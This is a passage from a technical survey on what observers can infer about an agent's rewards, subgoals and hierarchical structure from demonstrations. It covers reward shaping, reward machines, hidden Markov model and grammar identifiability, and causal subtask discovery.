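A hierarchical explanation often gives each segment its own reward. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) divides demonstrations into stages at points where the type of motion changes consistently, then applies a standard inverse reinforcement learning method to find a local reward for each stage. If only the policy in each stage is known, the theorem of Cao and colleagues applies to each stage separately, so every local reward has its own free potential.

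Consider a grid of 25 cells in which the walker can move in four directions and the task ends at one exit cell. The other 24 cells have four rewards each, one per direction. The observer learns three independent action probabilities in each of these cells, which leaves one free number per cell, or 24 in total. If the task is divided into three segments, ending at the key, the door and the exit, each segment has 24 cells in which the walker still acts, so there are 72 free numbers.

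The increase comes from letting the reward depend on the stage, and cutting the walk into pieces is only one way to do that. A single reward function that depends on whether the walker has reached the key and the door would also have 72 free numbers, 24 for each stage. The observer also gets three times as many action probabilities, but in each cell of each stage there is still one too few to determine the rewards.

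Cells that the walker cannot reach during a segment add more free numbers. Suppose a wall with a locked door shuts off ten cells, including the exit, and the door opens when the walker reaches the cell in front of it with the key. In each of the first two segments, the walker can act in only 14 cells, which contribute 14 free numbers. The observer sees no choices in the ten cells behind the door, so all four rewards in each of them are free, which adds 40 more. The first two segments then have 54 free numbers each and the last has 24, for a total of 132.

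This freedom is not a serious problem for Krishnan and colleagues, because they want rewards that help a robot learn quickly. In a simulated parking task, their rewards led to a policy with an 80% success rate in 32% fewer time steps than rewards from the standard method without stages. They point out that differently shaped rewards can lead to different learning speeds, so fast learning with a reward is weak evidence about whether the demonstrator had that reward.

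### Rewards for reaching one state

One way to eliminate the free potentials is to allow only rewards for reaching a single state, as in the simplest version of the subgoal model of Šošić and colleagues. Adding a nonzero potential to such a reward would usually produce rewards or penalties in other cells, which this restriction excludes. The observer then has to find one cell and one reward size for each segment, instead of 24 free numbers.

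A milder rule allows any reward that depends only on the state, not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that in deterministic environments such a reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

The corridor passes this test because the walker can either stay in cell 0 or move to cell 1. We can then distinguish the value of the key's cell from that of the exit, because the walker receives a reward that depends only on the state at every visit. A walker that valued cell 4 would therefore keep returning to it. Valuing a cell in this way is different from wanting to pick up the key once.

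A grid fails the test if the walker must move to a neighboring cell at every step. If the cells are colored like a chessboard, every move changes the color, so adding a number c to the reward in all black cells and subtracting c/γ in all white cells leaves behavior unchanged. The single-state rule also excludes this change.

The single-state rule does not determine whether there were segments. The corridor's 512 lists of intermediate cells, all equivalent under the undiscounted rule, already satisfy the single-state rule. The single-state rule also excludes the walker that earns 30 for the key and 70 at the exit, although no demonstration provides evidence against that walker. An observer who applies the single-state rule gets simpler rewards because of the rule, and would get them even if the demonstrator valued both the key and the exit.

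### What observers can recover about reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that tracks progress through a task. It moves between nodes when certain events occur, and the reward for an event depends on the current node. This makes it a natural way to write down a sequence of subgoals. For example, a machine for the corridor might have nodes for "no key", "has key" and "door open".

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, prove what an observer can learn about such a machine without seeing its rewards or nodes. They assume the demonstrator is soft-optimal and knows the current node. The observer knows the environment, the event each state produces, and an upper limit u on the number of nodes. The observer also knows the probability of each action in each state after every possible history of events up to some length.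 Many demonstrations can approximate these probabilities, but the paper does not establish how many are needed.

If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. The method therefore uses a solver to look for the smallest machine in which the two histories in every such pair lead to different nodes, and then infers the rewards with a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning.

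With |S| states in the environment, histories of length |S|u² are enough to guarantee a machine that is "policy-equivalent" to the true one. Soft-optimal agents with policy-equivalent machines would choose each action with the same probability in every state after every possible history. If the true machine and a rival run side by side, they can produce at most |S|u² combinations of a state, a node of the first machine and a node of the second. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Any disagreement between the machines therefore already appears in a history no longer than |S|u².

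In one example, an agent patrols four rooms of a 16-cell grid in a fixed order. With a limit of four nodes, the guarantee requires histories of length 256, but length 6 was enough. The solver found six machines, all the true machine with its nodes renamed. The patrol is a favorable case because the right move in a room depends on which rooms the agent has already visited.

The corridor has no such dependence. Under the undiscounted Boltzmann rule, a walker in cell 3 steps right with the same probability before it reaches the key as after it has picked up the key and wandered back. No two histories need to lead to different nodes, so the smallest machine has one node. That machine would reproduce the behavior perfectly even if the walker had three aims.

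Another example from Shehab and colleagues shows that equivalent machines can differ in an important way. A robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another while avoiding a bad arrangement. If it succeeds, it earns a reward forever. If it passes through the bad arrangement, it gets a small reward and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect the reward, so it moves at random, and success looks the same as failure. With four nodes allowed, the solver found more than 1,000 consistent machines. With three nodes it found only one, apart from renaming, but the true machine has four nodes, so preferring the smallest machine selected the wrong one.

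Even an observer who has identified the right nodes cannot tell which of them carry the reward. If we assign an arbitrary number φ(u) to each node u, and add γφ(u′) − φ(u) to the reward whenever the machine goes from node u to node u′, the additions cancel as before, so the new machine is policy-equivalent to the old one. An observer might discover that a demonstrator behaves differently once it has a key, without learning whether the demonstrator values the key.

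Other methods are given the structure instead of inferring it. In a key-and-door task from *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022), a person draws the reward machine and leaves eight numbers blank, and a program infers those numbers from demonstrations. The stages in the result therefore come from the person who drew the machine.

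### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

All these theorems assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns its reward into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that produces a policy for any given reward. The observer sees the policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

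Many pairs of a planner p and a reward R explain the same behavior π. A planner that ignores its reward and always produces π is compatible with every reward. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward also produces π if the reward is 1 for each action the agent takes and 0 for the others. And if p and R explain the behavior, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then applies p. With this second pair, the agent has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them.

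When an observer assumes a hierarchy, that hierarchy is part of the planner. The corridor walker may want only the exit and have a planner that breaks long routes into the key, the door and the exit. Or it may have a flat planner and want both the key and the exit. Whether the key is a waypoint or a goal therefore depends on whether it belongs in the planner p or the reward R. Potential shaping moved value between the key and the exit with the planner held fixed. Letting the planner vary also allows the key to be removed from the reward altogether.

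Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair does not help. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. Any pair (p, R) that explains the behavior π can be used to produce it, so K(π) can exceed K(p, R) by at most a small constant. Conversely, a short program can turn π into one of the degenerate pairs, such as one whose planner ignores its reward. The degenerate pair is therefore never much more complex than the true one, and it can be much simpler. In the corridor, "always step right" is shorter than any description of a walker that knows about keys and plans a route.

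The constant leaves some room for doubt. Its size depends on the programming language, and under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a difference of twenty bits changes the probability by a factor of about a million. But the argument gives no reason to expect these differences to systematically favor the true pair.

One could reply that observers need not treat every planner as plausible, and that modest assumptions may be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. For example, assuming that people choose better actions more often than worse ones excludes both the planner that ignores its reward and the one that pursues the opposite.

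This assumption does not settle the question about the key. The myopic walker that likes stepping right satisfies it, and so do the walkers that divide the prize between the key and the exit in different ways. The observer also has to restrict the reward to exclude these walkers, and restrict the planner further to decide between flat and nested plans. Bayesian methods can replace these restrictions with prior probabilities, but when two explanations fit the data equally well, their relative probability stays the same as in the prior.

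Some of these assumptions can be tested. If the reward can be any function of state and action, the theorem of Cao and colleagues implies that every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so no behavior in one environment could refute the assumption of soft-optimality. But if the reward can depend only on the state, many policies have no matching reward. In a grid with four moves, the action probabilities give three equations and one unknown per cell. If these equations have no solution, either the assumed planner or the assumed form of the reward is wrong.

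## Proofs that hidden states and grammars leave grouping and depth open

Even an observer who knew all of the demonstrator's rewards would have to infer which option was running at each step. Options are not recorded directly, so they are hidden states in the statistical sense. Statisticians have studied what can be inferred about a hidden sequence from a visible one since the 1960s.

The standard tool here is the hidden Markov model, which has a hidden state that changes at random from step to step, with probabilities that depend only on the current hidden state. At each step the hidden state also produces a visible symbol at random. For a demonstrator with options, the hidden state is the option now running and the symbol is the action. The state of the environment is an input that affects both the next option and the action.

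If the input never changes, the two models are the same. Suppose a demonstrator sits at a panel with two buttons, and pressing them changes nothing else. The options then form an ordinary hidden Markov chain with the presses as its symbols, and any theorem about hidden Markov models applies to this demonstrator.

In most tasks the input does change, and there is less theory for models whose probabilities vary over time, as *Bivariate modelling of precipitation and temperature using a non-homogeneous hidden Markov model* (2018) points out. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) extends identifiability results to models with exogenous inputs, which the hidden chain and its symbols do not influence. A demonstrator's actions influence the next state of the environment, so these results don't automatically apply.

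### What an observer can recover up to relabeling

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, prove that an observer who knows the number r of hidden states can generally recover all the parameters, apart from the names of the states. The observer only needs the probabilities of short runs of symbols. If there are κ possible symbols, runs of length 2k + 1 are long enough when

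(k + κ − 1 choose κ − 1) ≥ r.

For the panel with two buttons, the left side is k + 1. An observer of four options therefore needs k = 3, which means runs of seven presses. With four buttons, runs of three are enough.

The proof uses the fact that, given the hidden state at the middle of the run, the earlier symbols, the middle symbol and the later symbols are independent of one another. The probabilities of all possible runs therefore form a three-way table that is the sum of r simple tables, one for each hidden state. There are usually many ways to split a two-way table into such a sum, but a theorem by Kruskal gives a condition under which there is only one way to split a three-way table.

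Kruskal's condition concerns how well each part of the run distinguishes the hidden states. A part's rank is the largest number I such that any I of the hidden states give that part linearly independent distributions. For r hidden states, the three ranks must add up to at least 2r + 2, which is 10 for four states. A single press of one of two buttons has a rank of at most 2, so the earlier and later presses must each have rank 4. Three presses on each side can be enough.

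The result holds generically, which means that parameters drawn at random have zero probability of being an exception. The exceptions all satisfy certain polynomial equations, so they fill no volume in the space of parameters, just as a line fills no area in a plane. One exception is a model whose hidden states all produce the symbols with the same probabilities, because its symbols carry no information about the hidden chain. The corridor walker's options have this property under the undiscounted rule.

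A theorem about generic chains of options does not guarantee that the special chains produced by a hierarchy are identifiable, because a demonstrator's options are not random draws and a whole family of structured models can be exceptions. *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees* (Hsu, Kakade and Liang, 2012) discusses one such family, in which the hidden state never changes. An observer who knows only how often each pair of symbols occurs at each pair of positions can identify a generic hidden Markov model from sequences of three or more symbols, but cannot identify the models with a constant hidden state from sequences of any length.

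The observer's model must also have the right number of hidden states. Suppose the process has two, and moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.3 and back with probability 0.1. An observer who assumes three states can split state 2 into copies 2a and 2b that produce the same symbols. The probabilities of moving from state 1 to the two copies must add up to 0.3, and each copy must return to state 1 with probability 0.1. Each copy can divide its remaining 0.9 between 2a and 2b in any way. This leaves three numbers that no amount of data can determine. Allman and colleagues assume that the observer knows the number of hidden states, and describe this as crucial to their approach.

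They also assume that the chain has settled into its long-run frequencies, whereas most demonstrations begin at the start of a task. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) makes the same assumption and, under further conditions, needs only three consecutive observations. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) gives a result for chains with any starting distribution, but it uses (2K + 1)(K² − 2K + 2) + 1 consecutive observations for K hidden states. With four options, that is 91 observations, which is more steps than many demonstrations contain.

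### When switching depends on the environment

*Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) extends these results to systems that switch between several ways of moving, called regimes. It treats the probability of a record as a sum over all possible sequences of regimes, like the sum over hidden option sequences. If the distributions for different sequences are linearly independent, only one set of weights can produce the total. In the corridor, every sequence of options gives the same distribution over walks, so any weights produce the same total.

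The case closest to options is where the chance of switching depends on the system's current state. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* that, under suitable conditions, the observations determine the regimes and the switching probabilities, apart from relabeling. They assume that each regime moves the system by a Gaussian step with its own mean or covariance. In some region, regimes must also be "sticky", meaning each is more likely to continue than to end. Some histories must also arrive at the same point but leave the observer more than 50% confident in different regimes. The corridor has no such histories, since a walk to cell 5 looks the same under every option.

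Their method can also identify the number of regimes, as can the method in *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026), which lets each step depend on several earlier ones. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues can do this because they require every regime to be different. The number they identify is the number of distinct ways of moving. Carrying a cup to the sink and carrying it to the table might involve one regime or two, depending on how the person walks, regardless of whether that person thinks of them as separate skills. Their model also has only one level of regimes and no separate termination function, so it leaves open whether a regime continued or ended and restarted.

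### Flattening a hierarchy and regrouping it

Identifying every hidden state and every switching probability is not enough to identify a hierarchy. *The Hierarchical Hidden Markov Model* (Fine, Singer and Tishby, 1998) introduces a model in which a hidden state can contain a smaller hidden Markov model. A larger state starts one of its substates in what the paper calls a vertical transition. The substates then follow one another in horizontal transitions until the process reaches an end state and control returns to the larger state. Only the smallest states produce symbols.

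Suppose a cook has two larger skills, "prepare" and "cook". Preparing consists of washing and chopping, and cooking consists of stirring and seasoning. After washing, the cook chops with probability 0.8 and stops preparing with probability 0.2. Cooking starts with stirring 60% of the time. The probability of going from washing to stirring is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Working out all the other moves in the same way gives a single chain over the four smallest states:

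| From | To wash | To chop | To stir | To season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | 0 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Chop | 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Stir | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Season | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0 |

This chain gives every demonstration the same probability as the hierarchy does. Fine and colleagues note that one can flatten any of their hierarchical models this way. Murphy and Paskin describe the general procedure in *Linear Time Inference in Hierarchical HMMs*. It creates one flat state for each possible stack, which is the list of all states currently running, from largest to smallest.

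The observer can also put the four states into new groups in 15 ways: one with a single group, seven with two groups, six with three and one with four. Any of these groupings can reproduce the table if the upper level can depend on which small state ran last.

For example, the observer could group washing with stirring, and chopping with seasoning. A run of actions in the wash-stir group ends after washing with probability 0.80 + 0.08 = 0.88, and the next group then starts with chopping 91% of the time (0.80 / 0.88) and with seasoning 9% of the time. After stirring, the run ends with probability 0.65, and the next group starts with chopping 23% of the time and seasoning 77% of the time. These numbers reproduce the table exactly. Adding another level above the groups increases the number of possible arrangements from 15 to 60, counting those in which a level adds nothing.

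The model of Fine and colleagues is stricter, because the choice of the next larger state can depend only on which larger state has just ended, and the choice of the first substate only on which larger state is starting. This excludes the wash-stir group, because the chop-season group would have to start differently after washing than after stirring. The original grouping meets both conditions, because cooking starts with stirring 60% of the time whether the cook was washing or chopping before.

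However, nine of the 15 groupings pass, including the original. Two of the other eight are the extremes, with all four states together or all four apart. Two more keep only one of the original pairs together. The last four put three states in one group and leave the fourth on its own. These always pass because only one state is outside the larger group, so there is no second way of entering or leaving that group to compare. An observer who is sure that the restriction is true can reject six groupings but still can't determine whether "prepare" and "cook" are real.

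The options framework restricts the upper level further. Murphy and Paskin describe it as a hierarchy without horizontal transitions, so the choice of the next option does not depend on which option just ended. This restriction made the earlier example with three options solvable.

Another useful restriction is to require that two larger skills share a smaller one. Murphy and Paskin give an example in which the same submodel produces a string of x's and y's, either between "a" and "b" or between "c" and "d". A flat model needs two copies of the submodel to record whether the string began with "a" or "c". If the hierarchy is right, the copies must behave identically, so a difference between them would count against the hierarchy. But if the copies match, the flat model fits just as well. The copies also make it harder to apply the theorems on hidden Markov models, because some of them require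 every hidden state to have a different distribution of symbols.

Researchers often choose the hierarchy before they see the data. Fine and colleagues trained two models on the same set of about 5,000 sentences from English stories. One had two levels, and its substates produced strings much like those of an ordinary hidden Markov model. The other had three levels and an uneven structure. Its deepest states tended to produce fragments such as "ing" and "th", while higher states tended to produce words and phrases such as "where" and "is not". The three-level hierarchy is plausible for English, but Fine and colleagues chose the number of levels, and training could not change it.

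Several levels can be identified in a different kind of hierarchy. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) considers L layers of continuous hidden variables, such as the seasonal, monthly and daily influences on the weather. Each layer depends on its own past and on the layer above, and only the lowest directly affects the observations. The paper proves that 2L + 1 adjacent observations are enough to identify the layers jointly, up to an invertible transformation. With additional assumptions, the observer can also separate the layers from one another.

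The proof requires that different distributions of the hidden variables always lead to different distributions of the next L observations. An extra level that never affects behavior, such as "do the whole task", violates this condition, so the theorem excludes redundant levels by assumption. It also takes the arrangement of the layers as given. The layers take new values at every step, so the theorem does not address where a skill begins or ends.

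### Two trees for one string

Grammars allow more nesting than these models, because a rule can apply inside its own result without any limit on depth. A context-free grammar consists of rules for replacing a symbol with a sequence of other symbols until only visible ones remain. Let a stand for getting the key, b for opening the door and c for reaching the exit. One grammar has the rules

S → Xc and X → ab,

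and another has

S → aY and Y → bc.

Both grammars start from S and produce only the string abc. The first groups the key with the door, giving the tree [[a b] c]. The second groups the door with the exit, as the nested plan for the corridor does, giving [a [b c]].

Linguists call two grammars weakly equivalent if they produce the same strings, and strongly equivalent if they also assign the same trees to those strings. The two grammars here are weakly but not strongly equivalent. When rules have probabilities, two grammars are observationally equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and give each string the same probability. A demonstration is a string without its tree, so it cannot provide evidence for strong equivalence. If every group has exactly two members, a string of three symbols has two possible trees and a string of ten has 4,862.

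More varied demonstrations do not necessarily help. Suppose the observer also sees dbc, in which the demonstrator gets a spare key, d, instead. Adding X → db to the first grammar or S → dY to the second accounts for this sequence. Both grammars then have three rules of the same length, so even an observer who prefers short grammars cannot choose between them.

If the observer instead sees bca alongside abc, the second grammar needs only one more rule, S → Ya, while the first needs two, such as S → bZ and Z → ca. A preference for short grammars would then favor treating b and c as a unit. Programs that discover skills by compressing demonstrations into a grammar rely on this kind of preference. The longer grammar still produces the same strings, so the choice between the two depends on the preference rather than the likelihood.

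### A rank test for probabilistic grammars

The two grammars can also be combined into one in which S becomes Xc with probability p and aY with probability 1 − p. The string abc has probability 1 whatever p is, so the derivative of its probability with respect to p is zero. Hsu and colleagues turn this idea into a general test for models of sentences and their trees.

The test computes a matrix, the Jacobian, at a random setting of the parameters. Each entry is the rate at which the probability of one visible pattern changes with one parameter. If the rank equals the number of parameters, every small change in the parameters has a visible effect. If the rank is lower, the parameters can move in some direction without any visible effect, and infinitely many settings fit equally well. Hsu and colleagues prove that the test gives the right answer with probability 1. Full rank means that only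 finitely many settings fit, apart from a set of exceptions with zero volume.

Simply counting parameters can be misleading. One of their grammars has ten parameters when there are two hidden categories and four words. Two-word sentences give 16 frequencies, more than the number of parameters, but the grammar still fails the test because some of those frequencies are redundant.

Hsu and colleagues applied the test to several models, with up to eight different words and sentences of up to nine words:

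| Model | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General probabilistic grammar | The two parts of a phrase can depend on each other | Fails for sentences of three, four and five words, even if the observer knows the probability of every sentence |
| Grammar with independent parts | Given the phrase, its left and right parts are independent | Passes for three or more words if the observer knows enough about triples of words |
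| Dependency models | Words depend directly on other words, with no hidden categories | Pass for three or more words, using only frequencies of pairs |

They believe that the general grammar fails for every sentence length, but they did not prove this. The results for grammars in the table assume that the vocabulary has at least as many words as there are hidden categories. With four categories and a vocabulary of only two words, the grammar with independent parts needs sentences of at least eight words if the observer knows only the frequencies of pairs. Demonstrations may also violate the assumption, because an agent may have many skills but only a few actions.

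The general grammar is not identifiable even though Hsu and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that every tree shape is equally likely. In an ordinary probabilistic grammar, the probability of each tree shape depends on the rules, so the observer would also have to infer how often the demonstrator used each grouping.

The independence restriction is a strong claim about skills. If "leave" consists of opening the door and reaching the exit, the restriction means that how the demonstrator opens the door gives no information about how it then reaches the exit. A demonstrator who kicks the door open and then runs would violate it, unless kicking and running belonged to a separate skill such as "leave in a hurry". A pass also concerns only the grammar's parameters. An observer may still be unable to tell which tree produced a particular sentence, because two trees may both be likely under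 the correct parameters.

### Why convergence does not prove uniqueness

Identifiability results do not provide a method for finding the parameters. Zhang and Paschalidis study expectation-maximization, the usual method for options. It starts with a guess about the parameters and calculates the probability that each option was running, or ended, at each time step. It then chooses the parameters that best fit the demonstration weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both calculations with the new parameters.

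Zhang and Paschalidis prove that, under their assumptions and with high probability, the guess θ⁽ⁿ⁾ after n rounds satisfies

‖θ⁽ⁿ⁾ − θ*‖ ≤ κⁿ ‖θ⁽⁰⁾ − θ*‖ + Δ / (1 − κ),

where θ* is the true setting, κ < 1 is the factor by which a round would shrink the error with unlimited data, and Δ limits the sampling error in each round. For example, if κ is 0.8, Δ is 0.01 and the first guess is 0.2 away from the truth, the error after ten rounds is at most about 0.07. It can never be guaranteed to fall below 0.05 without a longer demonstration, which allows a smaller Δ.

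The theorem applies only if the first guess is close enough to the truth and the demonstration starts from the process's long-run behavior. The observer must also know the number of options and the correct mathematical form of the policies. The proof relies on a small amount of random switching that the model adds, and the observer must know its probability.

The "identifiability" assumption requires each round to have a single best update for any guess near the truth. This is weaker than requiring that only one parameter setting could have produced the observed distribution. If a distant setting θ† gives every demonstration the same probability as the true setting θ*, the algorithm could converge to either, depending on its first guess, and both runs would look equally successful.

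In their four-state example, every run started with each of the three parameters only 0.1 below its true value. After about 300 rounds, the average error over 50 samples rose slightly and then leveled off, because some runs had converged to bad solutions for their particular sample. Running the algorithm from many different starting guesses can help reveal rival solutions, but Allman and colleagues caution that this relies on the number of solutions being finite. Duplicate options and redundant levels produce infinitely many, so agreement among a few runs is weak evidence that no other hierarchy fits.

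## Proofs that task structure can be recovered, and the assumptions they need

Several recent papers offer proofs that an observer can recognize subgoals from demonstrations, or work out which time steps serve which task, without assuming a particular formula for the demonstrator's policy or reward. Most of these proofs use methods from causal discovery, which infers causes from patterns of dependence and independence among variables.

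### Confounders, mediators and selection variables

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one of them tells us nothing more about the other. Suppose a state s and an action a are connected only through a variable d. There are three main possibilities:

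| Role of d | Graph | s and a if we ignore d | s and a if we know d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | s ← d → a | Dependent | Independent |
| Mediator | s → d → a | Dependent | Independent |
| Collider | s → d ← a | Independent | Dependent |

The last row is the least intuitive. Two coin tosses are independent, but if a bell rings whenever they match, someone who hears the bell can work out one toss from the other. A selection variable is a collider that determines which cases enter the data. The bell would be one if someone recorded the tosses only when it rang.

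Two assumptions connect the graph to the data. Under the Markov condition, each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect, which rules out dependencies that the graph cannot explain. Faithfulness rules out independencies that the graph does not imply.

Assuming faithfulness excludes much of the ambiguity in the corridor. A walker who always steps right takes the same action in every cell, so the action is independent of both the cell and the subgoal, even if both cause it. Under the undiscounted Boltzmann rule, the action varies with the cell but is independent of the subgoal given the cell. If the subgoal causes the action, both cases violate faithfulness. An observer who assumes faithfulness therefore assumes that subgoals have a detectable statistical effect, which they lack in observationally equivalent explanations.

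### Subgoals as selection variables

Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024) argue in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* that subgoals are selection variables. In their example, a person who wants to go picnicking first shops and then drives to the park. These actions cause the picnic, and a recording of a successful picnic contains only actions that led to one. The weather, by contrast, is a confounder, because it affects what the person does but the person cannot change it.

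In their graphs, the state and action at time t are connected through a variable dₜ, which is a confounder, a mediator or a selection variable. Together, the state and action also cause the next state. If the Markov condition and faithfulness hold, and dₜ has the same single role at every step, three propositions follow:

1. If sₜ and aₜ are dependent given dₜ, then dₜ is a selection variable.
2. dₜ is a selection variable if and only if that dependence holds and dₜ and aₜ₊₁ are also dependent given dₜ₊₁.
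3. If dₜ is a selection variable, then sₜ₊₁ and dₜ are independent given sₜ and aₜ.

The first proposition rules out a confounder or a mediator, because conditioning on either would make the state and action independent. In the second, dₜ₊₁ is a collider between the previous subgoal and the new action. The third reflects the idea that the environment responds to the agent's actions, whatever its subgoal.

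Qiu and colleagues checked these patterns in a driving simulation with 50 trajectories for each of two routes. The state is the car's position and orientation, and the action is its change of direction. They also tested artificial sequences of colors. The table gives average p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding at least as much apparent dependence if the variables were independent.

| Hypothesis tested | Driving, steps tested separately | Driving, steps pooled | Colors |
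|---|---|---|---|
| sₜ and aₜ are independent given gₜ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| gₜ and aₜ₊₁ are independent given gₜ₊₁ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.008 | 0.00 |
| sₜ₊₁ and gₜ are independent given sₜ and aₜ | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Here gₜ is the subgoal. The results match the propositions, with clear dependence in the first two rows and none detectable in the third.

### Goal-directed policies pass the same tests

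All three tests use the value of the subgoal at each time step. An observer who has only states and actions must get these values from another source, so the observer can use the tests to assess a proposed subgoal variable but not to discover one.

In the color data, the action also depends on the state by definition. Each color has a number, the subgoal is the next color, and the action is defined as aₜ = sₜ − gₜ. (The sign is probably a mistake, because adding this action to the state would move it away from the subgoal, but reversing it makes no difference here.) Given the subgoal, the state determines the action exactly, so the first p-value had to be close to zero.

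A more serious problem is that Qiu and colleagues exclude the usual graph of a goal-directed policy by assumption, without testing it. In this graph, the state and subgoal both cause the action, sₜ → aₜ ← gₜ, and the formula shows that the color data have this structure. The proofs in their appendix compare only three graphs, in which the subgoal is a confounder, a mediator or a selection variable. The appendix also allows these roles to occur together and adds higher-level subgoals, but it never adds a direct arrow from state to action. They justify this by arguing that a policy describes an inference from states to actions, not a direct causal relation.

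An ordinary goal-directed policy would pass all three tests. A driver with a fixed destination turns left at one junction and right at another, so the state and action are dependent even when we know the goal. The previous goal influenced the previous action and therefore the current state, so it also helps predict the current action. The goal affects the next state only through the action.

A variable can pass even if it isn't a goal. Suppose a driver steers by the car's true position, and gₜ is a noisy satellite reading of that position. Because the reading is noisy, the true position still helps predict the steering when we know the reading. An earlier reading also helps predict the next action, because two noisy readings locate the car better than one. But if we know the true state and the action, the reading doesn't help predict the next state.

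Selection and ordinary choice can also be exactly equivalent. Suppose a walker tosses a fair coin at each step to go left or right. A recorder approves each step to the right with probability 0.9 and each step to the left with probability 0.1, and keeps only walks of a fixed length in which every step was approved. The chance of approval is 0.5 in every cell, so the filter favors no cell. In the remaining walks, 90% of steps go right, just as they would if the walker had deliberately chosen right with probability 0.9. Qiu and colleagues describe a related parallel, in which conditioning on each action being optimal can yield a reward-maximizing policy.

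The disagreement is partly about what "subgoal" means. Qiu and colleagues use it for a variable that indicates whether the agent has carried out a certain pattern of behavior. Actions cause that outcome, whereas an aim comes before the action and helps cause it. The corridor walker gets the key under every explanation, so knowing that it got the key does not reveal whether it was aiming to.

### The smallest set of options

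Qiu and colleagues define subtasks as the smallest set of options that can generate all the demonstrated segments, where segments that require different policies in the same state must belong to different options. If some drivers turn left at a crossroads and others turn right, the observer therefore needs at least two options.

In the corridor, one option that always steps right is enough. The definition minimizes the number of options but not the number of segments, so it does not determine where this option ends.

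To find subtasks in practice, Qiu and colleagues approximate the data by adding up copies of a few short patterns. One set of numbers stores the patterns, and another marks where each pattern starts. They describe two kinds of ambiguity in the result:

- In type A, different patterns share similar parts, so more than one pattern can explain the same stretch of data. "Take the key to the door" and "take the key to the safe" would both fit the moment when someone picks up the key. A penalty on overlap between patterns suppresses this.
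- In type B, the patterns are finer than desired. If one short pattern always follows another, the program could store them as a single long pattern. A penalty on the total number of pattern starts favors the longer one.

The type B penalty has a weight of 0.001. If a two-part behavior occurs ten times, the penalty is 0.01 when the behavior is stored as one pattern and 0.02 when it is stored as two. Both versions can reproduce the data equally well, so the penalty determines which one is chosen, as in the compression method of Jiang and colleagues.

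The experimenters' settings also influence where the boundaries fall. In the driving data, the program divided each trajectory at the two points where the routes cross. Each trajectory lasted about 110 steps, and the experimenters limited patterns to 40 steps, so covering a trajectory without overlap takes at least three patterns. With exactly three, the first boundary must fall between steps 30 and 40 and the second between steps 70 and 80. The program also recovered the color boundaries almost perfectly, but the experimenters had supplied the true number of patterns.

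### Finding selection without recording it

An observer can sometimes detect selection without seeing the selection variable. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies sequences in which hidden criteria determine which cases enter the data. For example, a study of people with healthy lifestyles might include a shopper partly because of a meal they bought earlier and partly because of a salad they bought later. The two purchases are then dependent in the study's data even if neither caused the other.

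Suppose steps 1 and 4 are dependent, and step 3 causes step 4. If step 1 also causes step 4, step 4 is a collider between steps 1 and 3, and conditioning on step 4 makes them dependent. If steps 1 and 4 are dependent only because of selection, conditioning on step 4 blocks the connection between steps 1 and 3. An observer who has accounted for the other connections can use this difference to distinguish selection from direct causation. Zheng and colleagues prove that this method identifies every selected pair when there are no hidden confounders, and they extend the result to some cases with hidden confounders.

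The proof needs restrictions on which steps can be connected. One restriction excludes selection variables that depend directly on two neighboring steps. Many subgoals would violate this. For example, reaching the key depends on four moves in a row. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem identifies only which pairs of steps the selection connects, not what the criterion was. An observer might learn that two actions had to fit together, but not whether they had to produce a picnic or a trip to the movies.

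### Which time steps serve which task

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, address something closer to the boundary question. They claim that an observer can recover, in a "fully unsupervised" way, which time steps serve which task, even if tasks overlap, stop and later resume. Their graph does include an arrow from each state to the action. Several actions affect each task, which makes the task a collider.

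The observer divides the T time steps into segments of equal length L ≥ 2. All steps in a segment must serve the same set of tasks, and each task must appear in at least two segments. Theorem 1 shows that, under the Markov condition and faithfulness, segments k and v both serve task gᵢ if and only if their last states are dependent given gᵢ and the states immediately before and after each of those last states.

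With two-step segments, for example, the observer can test whether steps 3–4 and steps 7–8 both serve task 1 by checking whether s₄ and s₈ are dependent given s₃, s₅, s₇, s₉ and g₁. Conditioning on the neighboring states blocks any influence between the segments through the environment. Other tasks are colliders that the observer does not condition on, so they create no dependence either. The remaining connection runs through the actions that contribute to task 1.

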